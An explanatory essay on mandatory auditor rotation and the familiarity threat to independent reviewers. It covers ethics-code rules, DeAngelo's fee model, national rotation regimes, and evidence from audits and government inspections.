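# Mandatory auditor rotation and the familiarity threat to independent reviewers

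## What auditors do, who pays them, and what rotation rules require

Mandatory auditor rotation is a legal requirement that a company change its outside auditor, or the person who leads the audit, after a fixed number of years. Legislators adopt it because they fear that a reviewer who audits the same company for years will slowly stop questioning its managers. Opponents answer that a new auditor knows less about the company and so misses more. The European Union and India limit how long an audit firm may stay, the United States limits only how long individual partners may stay, and in South Korea a public authority picks the auditor of many listed companies for three years in every nine. Any outside reviewer who keeps returning to the same subject faces the same difficulty, including the organisations that now test one AI model after another from a single developer.

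### The audit and the people in it

An audit is an outside accountant's check on whether a company's published accounts are free of material error or fraud. An error is material if it is large enough to change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts, such as an investor or a bank. Auditors study the business, decide where errors are most likely, and test samples of records there rather than rechecking every transaction. They also ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and challenge the estimates behind figures such as bad debts. They then publish an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture.

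The company, which auditors call the client, appoints an audit firm. One person in that firm, the engagement partner, leads the audit and is responsible for its conclusion. On large audits, a separate reviewer checks the main judgments before the firm issues its opinion. The audit committee, a group of the company's directors, deals with the auditor on the shareholders' behalf. Under the EU's 2014 audit regulation, the committee must normally put at least two candidates to the board and give reasons for preferring one of them. The shareholders then vote on the board's proposal.

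The client also pays the auditor, even though the people who most need an honest audit are outsiders. In *Accounting's Big Lie*, the US campaign group POGO calls this a fundamental conflict of interest and contrasts it with the US Supreme Court's view that an auditor is a "public watchdog" whose duty to the client's shareholders and creditors, and to the public, comes before any loyalty to the client.

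### Independence and the five threats to it

The accounting profession describes the problem in its international ethics code, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes and national bodies adopt. IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) announced the current edition in October 2025, with revisions on outside experts and sustainability reporting to follow in December 2026. ACCA, a professional body based in Britain, reprints the code in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

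Independence has two parts in the code. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. American usage has "in fact" for "of mind", as when Compliance Week advises audit committees to ask whether a service might impair the firm's independence in fact or appearance. A rotation limit acts directly on appearance, because outsiders can see how long an auditor has served but not the auditor's state of mind. Whether it also improves the auditor's judgment is an empirical question.

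The code sorts the dangers into five threats:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgment or behaviour.
- Self-review: the accountant has to judge work that they or their own firm did earlier, and does not judge it properly.
- Advocacy: the accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers.
- Familiarity: "due to a long or close relationship with a client, or employing organization," the accountant "will be too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work".
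- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively.

Under the code, a fee negotiated with and paid by the client always creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. The practice is allowed because the people who use company accounts generally accept it. If one listed company or similar client supplies more than 15 percent of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues the opinion. After five such years, the firm must stop auditing that client unless a regulator or professional body agrees that keeping the firm is in the public interest.

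The section on long association covers both a familiarity threat and a self-interest threat. The familiarity threat can arise from closeness to the client's senior managers, or from long exposure to the client's operations or financial statements, so an auditor with no personal ties to the finance director can still grow too used to the numbers. The self-interest threat arises because a partner may worry about losing a client of many years. Fixing one threat may not fix the other. If a public body took over paying the fee, for example, the partner would still know the finance director just as well as before.

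For audits of public interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, the code limits how long partners may serve. Nobody may be engagement partner, quality reviewer or another key partner for more than seven years in total. The engagement partner must then stay away for five consecutive years, the quality reviewer for three and other key partners for two. IESBA's *Stakeholder Questionnaire* records that the engagement partner's required absence was two years until a January 2017 revision. Short breaks do not reset the count, so a partner who leads an audit for four years and steps away for three may serve only three more. During the required absence, a partner may not advise the audit team on the client's affairs or manage the firm's relationship with the client.

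The code sets no limit on how long a firm can audit a client. For clients that are not public interest entities, it sets no fixed limit for partners either, but suggests milder measures, such as changing what a long-serving team member does or having someone outside the team review the work.

### Audit quality as a product of two chances

Whether any of this helps depends on what a good audit is. The definition most researchers start from is Linda DeAngelo's, from 1981. As Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote it, audit quality is the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and "report the breach". In symbols:

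audit quality = P(find) × P(report, given that the auditor has found it)

An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends on competence and effort, while the chance of reporting it depends on independence. Because the two probabilities multiply, an auditor who finds every problem but reports none is worth as little as one who finds none. Outsiders usually cannot tell which part of a bad audit failed, which is why DeAngelo has the market assess the combined probability. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) described a model in which an auditor can fail in the same two ways, by gathering too little evidence or by reporting it inaccurately, most notably when the client may offer more lucrative work.

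Long tenure could raise one of the two chances and lower the other. The example below uses invented numbers for a company whose accounts contain a material error.

| Year of the firm's tenure | Chance of finding the error | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| 15 | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 20 | 85% | 60% | 51% |

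An auditor learns the business quickly at first and then has little left to learn, but grows less willing to object throughout, so audit quality rises, peaks and then falls. If a company must change firms after year 10 and the new firm follows the same path, quality is lower at first but higher later. In year 11, the new firm has a 57 percent chance of reporting an error, compared with about 66 percent if the old firm had stayed. By year 15, the new firm's fifth year, its chance is 72 percent, compared with 60 percent for the old firm.

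The conclusion reverses if the chance of reporting stays at 95 percent however long the firm remains. The old firm would then reach 81 percent by year 10 and stay there, and every forced change would lose 24 points in the first year with no benefit. With the original numbers, the old firm's chance of reporting has to drop below about 67 percent (0.57 divided by 0.85) before a newcomer in its first year does better. Most of the dispute over rotation is therefore about how quickly auditors learn a client and how quickly they become less likely to report problems, and neither is easy to observe. Simunic and Stein complained in 1986 that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, although DeAngelo's account of how expected future fees tie an auditor to a client assumed one.

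### Five devices that often share one name

People use "auditor rotation" loosely for several rules that do quite different things. Suppose a listed manufacturer has kept the same audit firm for ten years.

Under partner rotation, a colleague replaces the engagement partner, but the firm keeps the audit, the working papers, most of the team and the fee. Under firm rotation, the whole firm must leave on a date it has known from the start. Compulsory tendering only requires the company to invite bids, and the old firm may bid and win. Under designation, a public authority chooses the next auditor instead of the company. A cooling-off period is the time a rotated firm or partner must wait before returning. Without one, a company could hire another firm for a year and then go back to the old one.

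The EU regulation combines most of these. An audit firm may serve a public interest entity for at most ten years, and years served by a firm it has bought or merged with count towards that limit. Neither the firm nor any member of its network within the Union may then audit the company for four years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender at the end of the first period, or up to 24 if two or more firms then audit it jointly. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) sets out the same options. A regulator can add two more years in exceptional cases.

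A company may not run its tender in a way that shuts out firms that earned less than 15 percent of the country's audit fees from public interest entities in the previous year, and it must consider what regulators have published about the bidders' work. The outgoing firm has to give its successor access to its earlier reports to the audit committee, which should slightly reduce the loss of knowledge. Within the firm, key partners must leave the audit after seven years and stay away for three, and other senior staff must rotate gradually so that the whole team never changes at once.

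The United Kingdom kept an amended version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) after it left the Union, with the same ten-year maximum for audit firms and the same seven-year limit and three-year break for partners. The table below compares these rules with those of other countries, for listed companies unless a row indicates otherwise. The year given is that of the rule described, and details may have changed since, as legislators often amend such rules.

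| Where, and which rule | Limit on the audit firm | Limit on the lead partner |
|---|---|---|
| International ethics code, 2025 edition | None by time; exit after five years of heavy fee dependence | 7 years, then 5 away |
| European Union, regulation of 2014 | 10 years, then 4 away; up to 20 with a tender or 24 with a joint audit, if the member state allows | 7 years, then 3 away |
| Italy, decree of 2010 as amended in 2016 | 9 years, then 4 away | 7 years, then 3 away |
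| United Kingdom, amended EU regulation and Companies Act 2006 | 10 years; up to 20 with a tender | 7 years, then 3 away; the regulator's own ethical standard generally sets 5 and 5 |
| South Korea, audit law in force from 2018 | 6 years of the company's own choice, then 3 years with a designated firm | 3 years |
| United States, securities rules of 2003 | None | 5 years, then 5 away |
| India, Companies Act 2013 | Two terms of 5 years, then 5 away | None fixed in the Act; shareholders may require rotation |
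| China, ministry rules of 2023 | State-owned enterprises: 8 years, at most 10 | 5 years, then 5 away |

Every country in the table except India sets a term for the lead partner in these rules, ranging from three to seven years. The countries differ widely on rotation of the audit firm. Italy can be stricter than the EU because the regulation lets member states set a shorter maximum. South Korea is the only country here where companies periodically lose the power to choose their auditor, because designation is a regular part of its cycle.

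"Cooling-off" also appears in rules unrelated to the length of an audit relationship. Compliance Week describes the American one-year wait before a company may hire certain former members of its audit team into jobs that oversee its financial reporting. ICAEW's *2025 Code of Ethics and auditor independence*, from the professional body for England and Wales, explains a two-year wait before an engagement partner may become the quality reviewer on the same audit, a rule meant to keep people from judging their own earlier decisions too kindly. In the EU, a regulator's inspector may not inspect an audit firm until at least three years after leaving that firm.

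### How researchers measure quality

Nobody observes DeAngelo's two probabilities directly. An error that an auditor missed, or found and kept quiet about, looks from outside like a company with no errors. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and four of them carry most of the evidence on rotation:

- Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that rests on management's estimates, and unusually large ones suggest manipulated accounts.
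- Restatements are a company's later corrections of accounts it has already published.
- Going-concern opinions are auditors' public warnings that a client may not be able to stay in business.
- Inspection findings are the faults that a regulator's inspectors identify in an audit firm's files and procedures.

Each measure of audit quality captures a different part of the definition. A restatement shows that an error got past the auditor, but not whether the auditor missed it or let it through, and it depends on someone discovering the error later. A going-concern opinion is closer to measuring the chance that an auditor reports a problem, because the auditor must publish unwelcome news about a paying client. Discretionary accruals are available for nearly every company and year, which is much of their appeal, but large accruals can also reflect honest managers' estimates. Inspection findings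 concern the audit work itself, which can be poor even when the company's accounts are correct.

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, presents DeAngelo's definition alongside one that DeFond and Zhang proposed in 2014, under which a better audit gives "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". The 2014 definition focuses on the quality of the resulting accounts rather than on whether auditors catch and report breaches. A study can find that rotation affects one of these and not the other.

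Different measures of audit quality can give very different results for the same audits. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) compared US inspection results with the accuracy of audit opinions. The chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, had called a 46 percent rate of deficient audits in its inspections "unacceptably high". Doxey and colleagues concluded that audit opinions are nonetheless extraordinarily accurate and that material misstatements seem to be becoming rarer. They estimated the market value that investors lose around the disclosure of material restatements at roughly 0.025 percent of the market's average value in a year. Both sides may be right, since inspectors look for missing work, while a restatement requires an actual error that someone later finds. A finding that rotation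 "improved audit quality" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the study used.

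## How expected future fees can keep an auditor quiet

An auditor who objects to a client's accounts may lose the client. How much that matters depends on what the client is worth to the firm, and DeAngelo's *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) supplied the standard way of calculating this. The paper replied to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to the Cohen Commission, which the American accounting profession had set up to review auditors' duties. Both had argued that lowballing, or winning a new client with a first-year fee below the cost of the first audit, impairs independence. DeAngelo agreed that a lowballing firm has something to lose, but argued that the threat to independence comes from the fees it expects later.

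### Where the surplus comes from

Two costs arise only when a company changes auditor. The new firm has to learn the client's systems and check the opening balances, a start-up cost that the old firm paid years ago. The client also bears a switching cost, because its managers must run a selection and explain the business to the new auditors.

Both costs protect the incumbent. A rival would need to recover its start-up cost, and the client would have to go through the trouble of switching, so the incumbent can charge more each year than the audit costs it before the client has a reason to leave. This yearly surplus is the quasi-rent. It equals the fee minus the avoidable cost, which is what the firm would save by dropping the client. Economists add "quasi" because the firm had to invest to earn the surplus, which may be no more than a fair return on that investment.

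Rival firms can work this out too. When a company invites bids, each bidder knows that the winner will collect the surplus in later years, so competition pushes the first fee down until the first year's loss equals the present value of everything that follows. If the relationship has no end date and r is the discount rate, the model gives:

yearly quasi-rent = r × (start-up cost + switching cost) / (1 + r)

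first-year loss = yearly quasi-rent / r

Suppose an audit firm charges 10 a year, in units of 100,000 dollars, and would save 8 a year by leaving. Its quasi-rent is the difference, 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that surplus from next year onwards is worth 2 / 0.10 = 20 today. These figures are consistent with a start-up cost of 16 and a switching cost of 6. The first audit then costs the winning firm 24 (the usual 8 plus 16 in start-up costs), and competition drives the first fee down to 4, so the firm loses 20 on that audit.

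Now suppose the auditor objects to something in the accounts and the managers threaten to change auditors. If they do, the company spends 6 on switching but saves 6 in fees next year, because a new firm will charge 4 instead of 10. The threat has force because carrying it out would cost the company nothing overall, while the auditor would lose 20.

The opening loss does not affect the firm's incentive to stay quiet, because neither silence nor objection will recover the money. Only the 20 still to come depends on keeping the client. If a regulator banned lowballing and forced the first fee up to 24, the winning firm would make a profit and still have the same 20 at stake in every later year. DeAngelo argues that firms charge a low first fee because they are competing for the expected surplus, and that it is the surplus that weakens independence.

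The formula also shows how a disclosure rule can both strengthen and weaken an auditor's independence. US-listed companies must publicly report a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. This makes it more awkward to dismiss an auditor for objecting, but it also raises the cost of switching, which increases the incumbent's surplus.

Switching costs alone can produce a surplus, even without the learning curve that Simunic and Stein found unproven. With a start-up cost of zero and a switching cost of 6, the yearly quasi-rent would be about 0.55 and the stake about 5.5.

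### What an end date does to the stake

Without a rotation limit, the stake in this example is 20 after the first audit and still 20 after the thirtieth. The model therefore gives no reason to expect an auditor to become more dependent on a client over time. The stake depends on the number of years still ahead, so a rotation rule reduces economic dependence by limiting those years.

With seven years left, a surplus of 2 a year is worth about 9.7. With one year left it is worth 1.8, and when the firm signs its last report none is left. A firm bidding for a ten-year term can expect only nine years of surplus after the first audit, so the first-year loss it can afford falls from 20 to about 11.5.

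These figures assume that the yearly fee stays at 10, but it would probably rise. Each new firm still has to spend 16 to get started, and it now has only ten years to recover the money. With the same bidding under a ten-year limit, the yearly fee settles at about 11.25 and the quasi-rent at about 3.25. The company pays about an eighth more for its audit, and the stake shrinks much more slowly than in the simple calculation. How much fees actually rose in Europe has to be settled with data.

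| Years left on the audit | Stake if the fee stays at 10 | Stake if the fee rises to 11.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | Not applicable |
| 9 | 11.5 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether an auditor speaks up also depends on the cost of being caught. Leaving conscience aside, a firm gains by objecting when

P(dismissal for objecting) × stake < P(exposure if silent) × loss from exposure

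Suppose the client would dismiss an objecting auditor half the time, silence has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm 100. The right-hand side is then 5. With no time limit, the left-hand side is 10, and the firm keeps quiet every year. With a ten-year limit and a fee of 10, the firm starts to object after its third audit, when seven years remain. If the fee rises to 11.25, it waits until three years remain.

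Mandatory rotation helps most in the final years of an auditor's term, when the firm has almost no future fees from the client left to lose and can expect a successor to read its files. The rule has the least effect in the first few years, when a new auditor also knows the least about the client.

### Reputation and the partner's own pay

That example assumed a loss from exposure, and DeAngelo's account of a single client does not explain where the loss comes from. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, bases a theory on the firm's other clients. The quasi-rents the firm earns from them act as a kind of security deposit, which it puts at risk if it misreports for any one client. He treats spreading fee income across many clients as key to private incentives for audit quality.

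A firm with 100 clients like the one above holds quasi-rents worth about 2,000, so a scandal that drove away one client in twenty would cost it about 100, the figure in the example. A firm with ten such clients would lose about 10, and a 5 percent chance of that loss is a weak reason to give up a client worth 20.

Rotation also shrinks the deposit if the limit applies to all 100 clients and the firm is at a different point in the ten years with each. At a fee of 10, the deposit falls from 2,000 to about 650, and the same scandal costs the firm about 32 instead of 100. The auditor in the example would then keep quiet until only one year remained. Rotation does not shrink fixed penalties, so it works better where courts and regulators can punish a bad audit heavily than where firms fear only for their reputation.

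The model also treats the audit firm as one person, but the firm's loss may be very different from the engagement partner's. In a firm that shares profits equally among 200 partners, a lost stake of 20 costs the lead partner 0.1. If the firm instead sets a partner's pay by the fees the partner brings in, losing one large client could badly damage the partner's career, even if the firm has plenty of other clients. The international ethics code forbids firms to reward key audit partners for selling other services to the clients they audit, but it allows ordinary profit-sharing, and partners still have a strong reason to keep a big audit.

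### Consulting work after the audit ends

The stake in the last row of the table is zero only if the audit firm's relationship with the company ends with the audit. A firm that has to step down can often start selling tax advice or consulting to the same company. Suppose it expects this work to bring a surplus of 3 a year for five years. On the day it signs its last audit report, the expected work is worth about 11.4, nearly as much as nine more years of auditing at a fee of 10.

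India is trying to limit these future fees by law. Its Companies Act already bars auditors from selling a company certain services while they audit it, including internal audit, actuarial work and investment banking. The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, which the government introduced on 23 March 2026, would bar auditors of prescribed classes of companies from providing "directly or indirectly, any non-audit services" to the company, its parent or its subsidiaries during the audit term and for three years afterwards (quoted in Gopika V, *Outgoing Auditors Barred From Providing Non-Audit Services To Company For 3 Years*). Chitravanshi (2026), in *Auditors feel the heat from 'cooling-off Bill' on conflict of interest*, calculates that a firm could sell the company no non-audit services for eight years if it audits for five, or for thirteen if it audits for ten.

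In the example, the ban's effect depends on whether the client delays the work or gives it to another firm. If the client waits three years and then hires the old firm for the full five years, the prospect falls from 11.4 to about 8.5. If the client permanently gives the first three years of work to another firm, the prospect falls to about 3.9.

The industry's objections to the bill describe future income from the client as part of the reason to take on an audit. A senior official at a Big Four firm told Financial Express that "Large firms often rely on future advisory revenue from the same client" and would have to charge more for audits without it. Auditors at these firms said companies' compliance costs would rise by 20 to 30 percent. They oppose the bill and would lose money under it, so their figure is a weak estimate, but the lowballing argument also predicts an increase. Some of that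 increase would only shift spending from consulting fees to audit fees. Ashok Haldia, a former secretary of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India who is on the other side of the argument, also told Chitravanshi that firms take audits for a low fee and then seek extra money by providing other services, which threatens their independence.

Companies are already reacting, though Parliament has not yet decided anything. Chitravanshi reports that one company asked a Big Four firm not to pitch for its audit because it wanted the firm's advice on customer relations, and that another Big Four firm missed a pitch because the client wanted it for tax work. A ban on later consulting may leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from, especially if the largest firms decide that advising a client pays better than auditing it. Firms may also find ways round the rule. Gaurav Pingle, a practising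 company secretary, expects some mid-sized firms to split off their consulting business to avoid losing it for three years.

The two sides disagree on whether the proposal is unusual. Gopika V writes that it brings India into line with global practice, while the auditors who spoke to Financial Express said that no other country has such a rule. They probably disagree because many countries have a cooling-off period before a firm or partner returns to the audit, but far fewer ban other work after the audit has ended. Chitravanshi's experts knew of no such ban in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Australia or the European Union.

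The ban may change before it becomes law. In a report on 3 August 2026, a joint committee of Parliament warned that the ban could restrict legitimate, low-risk services and would be onerous for company groups, joint audits and auditors who resign mid-term, according to Fox Mandal's *Joint Committee Recommends Changes to Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*. The ministry told the committee it would consider shortening the period. By the end of August, two people aware of the discussions had told Business Standard that the ministry might limit the ban to services the Act already prohibits during an audit (*MCA likely to ease three-year cooling-off period for auditors*, 2026). Parliament had not yet passed the bill, and the newspaper expected amendments in the winter session. Haldia called the idea of a one-year period a "flip-flop" under pressure from the industry.

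The narrower ban would do little about this dependence. Tax advice is not on the Act's list of prohibited services, so an auditor nearing the end of its term could still hope to become the company's tax adviser, and the managers it was auditing would still decide whether to hire it.

### Testing rotation against guaranteed tenure

The model implies two ways to protect an auditor who objects. Legislators can require rotation, which reduces the future fees the auditor stands to lose. Or they can stop the client from cutting off those fees by guaranteeing the auditor a minimum term, which researchers call mandatory retention. India uses both, since an auditor's term normally runs for five years and a company needs government approval to remove the auditor early.

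Field data seldom separate the effects of retention and rotation requirements, because countries tend to adopt them together and alongside other reforms. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) separated them in the laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*. Participants acting as auditors decided whether to issue reports biased in management's favour under four regimes: no requirement, retention only, rotation only, and both. They were less willing to do so under the two regimes with rotation than under the other two.

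Retention on its own did not have the same effect, which is a little surprising, since a client that cannot dismiss its auditor cannot threaten to do so. One explanation that fits DeAngelo's model is that a guaranteed term, unlike rotation, still allows the auditor to be reappointed. If there is no limit on reappointment, the quasi-rents beyond the guaranteed years are as large as before, and an auditor who wants them has to please the client before the term ends.

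The experiment is good evidence that people respond to an end date when money depends on it. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in an audit firm, because the experimenters set the payoffs and the participants were not risking careers or professional licences.

Rotation may make auditors more independent, but each new firm has to pay the start-up cost again. In *Improving Auditor Independence through Selective Mandatory Rotation*, Gietzmann and Sen (2002) used a game-theoretic model to weigh these effects and concluded that the better incentives outweigh the costs in markets with relatively few large clients.

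Arruñada's security deposit suggests why the number of clients matters. A firm with many clients already has a great deal to lose from a scandal, so rotation adds cost but little discipline. A firm that depends on a few large companies loses much of its income if one of them leaves, and the fees from the others are only a small deposit. Gietzmann and Sen's result supports rotation in such thin markets, which is why the word "selective" in their title is important. The EU's ten-year limit, by contrast, applies however many other clients an auditor has.

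## Whether reviewers grow less critical when no money is at stake

The future fees that an auditor stands to lose do not grow with tenure, so if auditors do become less critical over the years, something besides the audit fee may be the cause. That cause is hard to identify from company audits. After twenty years with a client, an audit firm may have sold it other services, and the people on the audit may know the finance director well and have read many sets of the client's accounts. If the firm then lets an error through, outsiders cannot tell whether money or familiarity was the reason.

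Researchers can separate the effect of familiarity from that of fees by studying audits in which the partner changes but the firm keeps the fee. They can also study government inspectors, whose salaries do not come from the businesses they inspect. If inspectors also find fewer problems when they return to the same place, income from the client cannot be the whole explanation.

### What returning inspectors find

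Florida's restaurant inspectors work for the state, and restaurants cannot dismiss them. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspection records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before.

That raw difference could mislead because the state might send new inspectors to restaurants already in trouble, or because restaurants might win over the inspectors they see often, which economists call regulatory capture. Jin and Lee tested and ruled out both explanations. In a 2014 working paper on the Florida inspections, they compared a new inspector's visit with a returning inspector's second visit and found a gap of 12.7 to 17.5 percent.

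Social auditors are private inspectors who check factories against the rules of a brand that buys from them, on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Sometimes the brand pays them and sometimes the factory or its agent does, but the brand nearly always decides who pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time and held constant who paid.

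Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, about 6.2 against an average of 6.5. Teams reported 8 percent fewer, about 5.9, when the factory or its agent paid. Familiarity therefore had its own effect, about half as large as the payer's. The 4 percent is an average over audits with both kinds of payer, so the gap might be different if brands paid for all of them.

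Factories also improved between audits. Compared with a factory's first audit, its second found 0.9 fewer violations, its third 2.2 fewer and its fourth 2.8 fewer, even after Short and colleagues allowed for returning auditors. A study that didn't account for this improvement would have attributed most of the decline to familiarity.

A higher count does not always mean a better inspection. Short and colleagues cite research by Bardach and Kagan, who found that new government inspectors know too little to judge which breaches are dangerous and so tend to report them all. Experienced inspectors may leave out harmless breaches on purpose. If so, part of Florida's gap could come from overzealous newcomers.

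One way to check whether reviewers grow less critical is to test whether their inspections predict later trouble. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, did this for medical device plants inspected by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators. They tested how well 4,767 inspection results over seven years predicted product recalls, using data on 2,863 recalls. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are "hard to manipulate", although manufacturers start most recalls.

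If an investigator stayed equally alert, findings from the third visit to a plant should predict recalls about as well as findings from the first. In *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2017), Ball said that first visits were "highly predictive" and repeat visits "not nearly as predictive". The plant's recall risk also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever the investigator concluded.

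Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports a 57 percent increase in the rate of recalls after an investigator's third visit. That figure is based on few inspections. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 285 third or later ones, about 6 percent of the total.

INFORMS, the journal's publisher, claimed in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total. That is a projection that nobody has tested in an experiment. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so if managers tended to send the same person back to troubled plants, repeat visits and recalls would go together even if the investigator stayed alert. Such assignments do not as easily explain why repeat inspections predict recalls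 less well, so that is the stronger result.

### Liking the people and taking their side

None of these studies observed what the inspectors were thinking, and Short and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the mechanism. At least three mechanisms are plausible, and they call for different remedies.

A reviewer who returns every year gets to know the managers, comes to see problems as they do and finds it unpleasant to accuse them. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their profession, were less likely to do so.

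Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that unconscious bias explained far more bad audits than corruption did. They wrote after the collapse of the energy company Enron, when public anger centred on corrupt accountants. People who would benefit from a conclusion tend to find the evidence for it more convincing, while sincerely believing they are being fair. Accounting leaves plenty of room for this bias because many rules require judgment, auditors have reasons to want the client to be right, and endorsing someone else's biased figure is easier than producing one.

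Some researchers think auditors become less critical the longer they work with a client. People are less willing to harm someone they know than a stranger. Upsetting a client has immediate consequences, while the consequences of a bad audit are distant and uncertain. An auditor who has let small errors pass may also have to admit last year's mistake in order to object to this year's accounts.

In one experiment, students received identical information about a company for sale and played the auditor of either the buyer or the seller. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly, even when the experimenters paid them for accuracy. In another, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases and were more likely to approve the treatment if they imagined the company was their own client.

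Threats do little against a bias that people cannot see in themselves, so Bazerman and colleagues wanted to remove its causes. They proposed that auditors work under fixed-term contracts that the client could neither end early nor renew, and that they stop consulting for audit clients.

The experiments support only part of this argument. Participants took an imaginary client's side within minutes, so a new auditor would presumably be biased from the first day, and rotation would replace one auditor who leans towards the client with another. The case for rotation depends on the bias growing over the years, which the experiments do not show.

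Critics also doubt that the bias persists in a real audit firm, where auditors work in teams, other partners review their judgments, and courts and regulators can punish mistakes. King (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, tested one of these conditions. Auditors who acted alone showed the bias, but it disappeared when they were in groups that pressed them to follow a shared norm. This agrees with Bamber and Iyer's finding on professional identity, though a group's norms can also favour keeping clients happy.

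### Changes too small to notice

A reviewer can also make mistakes without growing fond of the client. Someone who has seen last year's figures judges this year's against them, so a client that misstates its figures slightly more each year may never look suspicious.

Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this in four laboratory studies, reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. Participants reviewed other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. The estimates moved away from the truth in small steps for some participants and all at once for others. Participants were less likely to object to the gradual change, which the experimenters attributed at least partly to a failure to notice it. Both groups had the same kind of task and the same incentives, so money cannot explain the difference.

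These experiments need independent confirmation. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four later papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies misconduct, and the 2009 paper was not one of the four, but relying heavily on it alone would be unwise.

The effect is still plausible because small changes can add up without prompting an investigation. Suppose a company sets aside 5 million dollars for customers who will not pay, and its auditor investigates any balance that changes by more than 10 percent in a year. If managers who want higher profits cut the reserve by 8 percent a year, it falls by about a third in five years, to 3.3 million, and the auditor never investigates. Changing the auditor would help only if the new one compared the reserve with how many customers had failed to pay, rather than with last year's balance.

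### Checks that the client learns to expect

The third possibility is that the reviewer stays just as critical while the client learns what the reviewer looks for. Jin and Lee give this as one of the two best explanations for their results. Inspectors differ in strictness and in what they care about, and restaurants adjust their efforts to suit their inspector. If the usual inspector always checks the refrigerators, the owner keeps them cold and neglects the drains. That inspector can look carefully and report honestly but still find very little, until a colleague with different habits checks the drains and finds the problem.

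Managers of an audited company can learn in the same way which warehouses the auditor visits and how large a transaction must be before the auditor examines it. International auditing standards therefore require auditors to build some unpredictability into their procedures when they respond to the risk of fraud.

Making audits unannounced may not be enough, because a surprise visit does little good if the factory already knows which rooms the auditor will enter. In the factory data, unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that Short and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

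Reviewers can change their procedures without being replaced. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Jin and Lee (2013) studied Florida's introduction of a handheld device that reminded restaurant inspectors of 1,000 possible violations. Detected violations rose by 11 percent. Inspectors evidently miss some violations because of habit and memory, and a better checklist can reduce these misses at much less cost than a new inspector.

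### The nuclear inspectors' time limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. They work there full time and live nearby. The NRC charges plants for inspections, but it does not risk losing them as clients because they cannot switch to another regulator.

Familiarity can be a concern even when no money is at stake. According to NRC (1999), Congress responded to a 1980 report on the resident inspector programme with the concern that frequent contact with plant staff might cause inspectors to lose their objectivity. The NRC responded in part by limiting how long an inspector could stay at one site. In an early statement, however, it described having at least one colleague on site as the best way to reduce the risk, and it required at least two resident inspectors at every operating site.

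GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* reported that the NRC planned to move inspectors at least every five years but had not yet done so because it feared that many would resign. Moving would cost each inspector an average of $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed. In NRC (1997), staff reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more of them had left in each of the past four years. The Commission wanted the staff to weigh objectivity against continuity of expertise.

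The Commission then lengthened the limit twice. In 1998 it set a maximum of seven years, citing "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998). In June 2025 Commissioner Hanson voted for ten years because making inspectors move every seven made posts hard to fill (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The Commission gave the same reason for its decision (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It asked staff to assess later how this and similar changes had affected recruitment and retention, but did not mention assessing objectivity.

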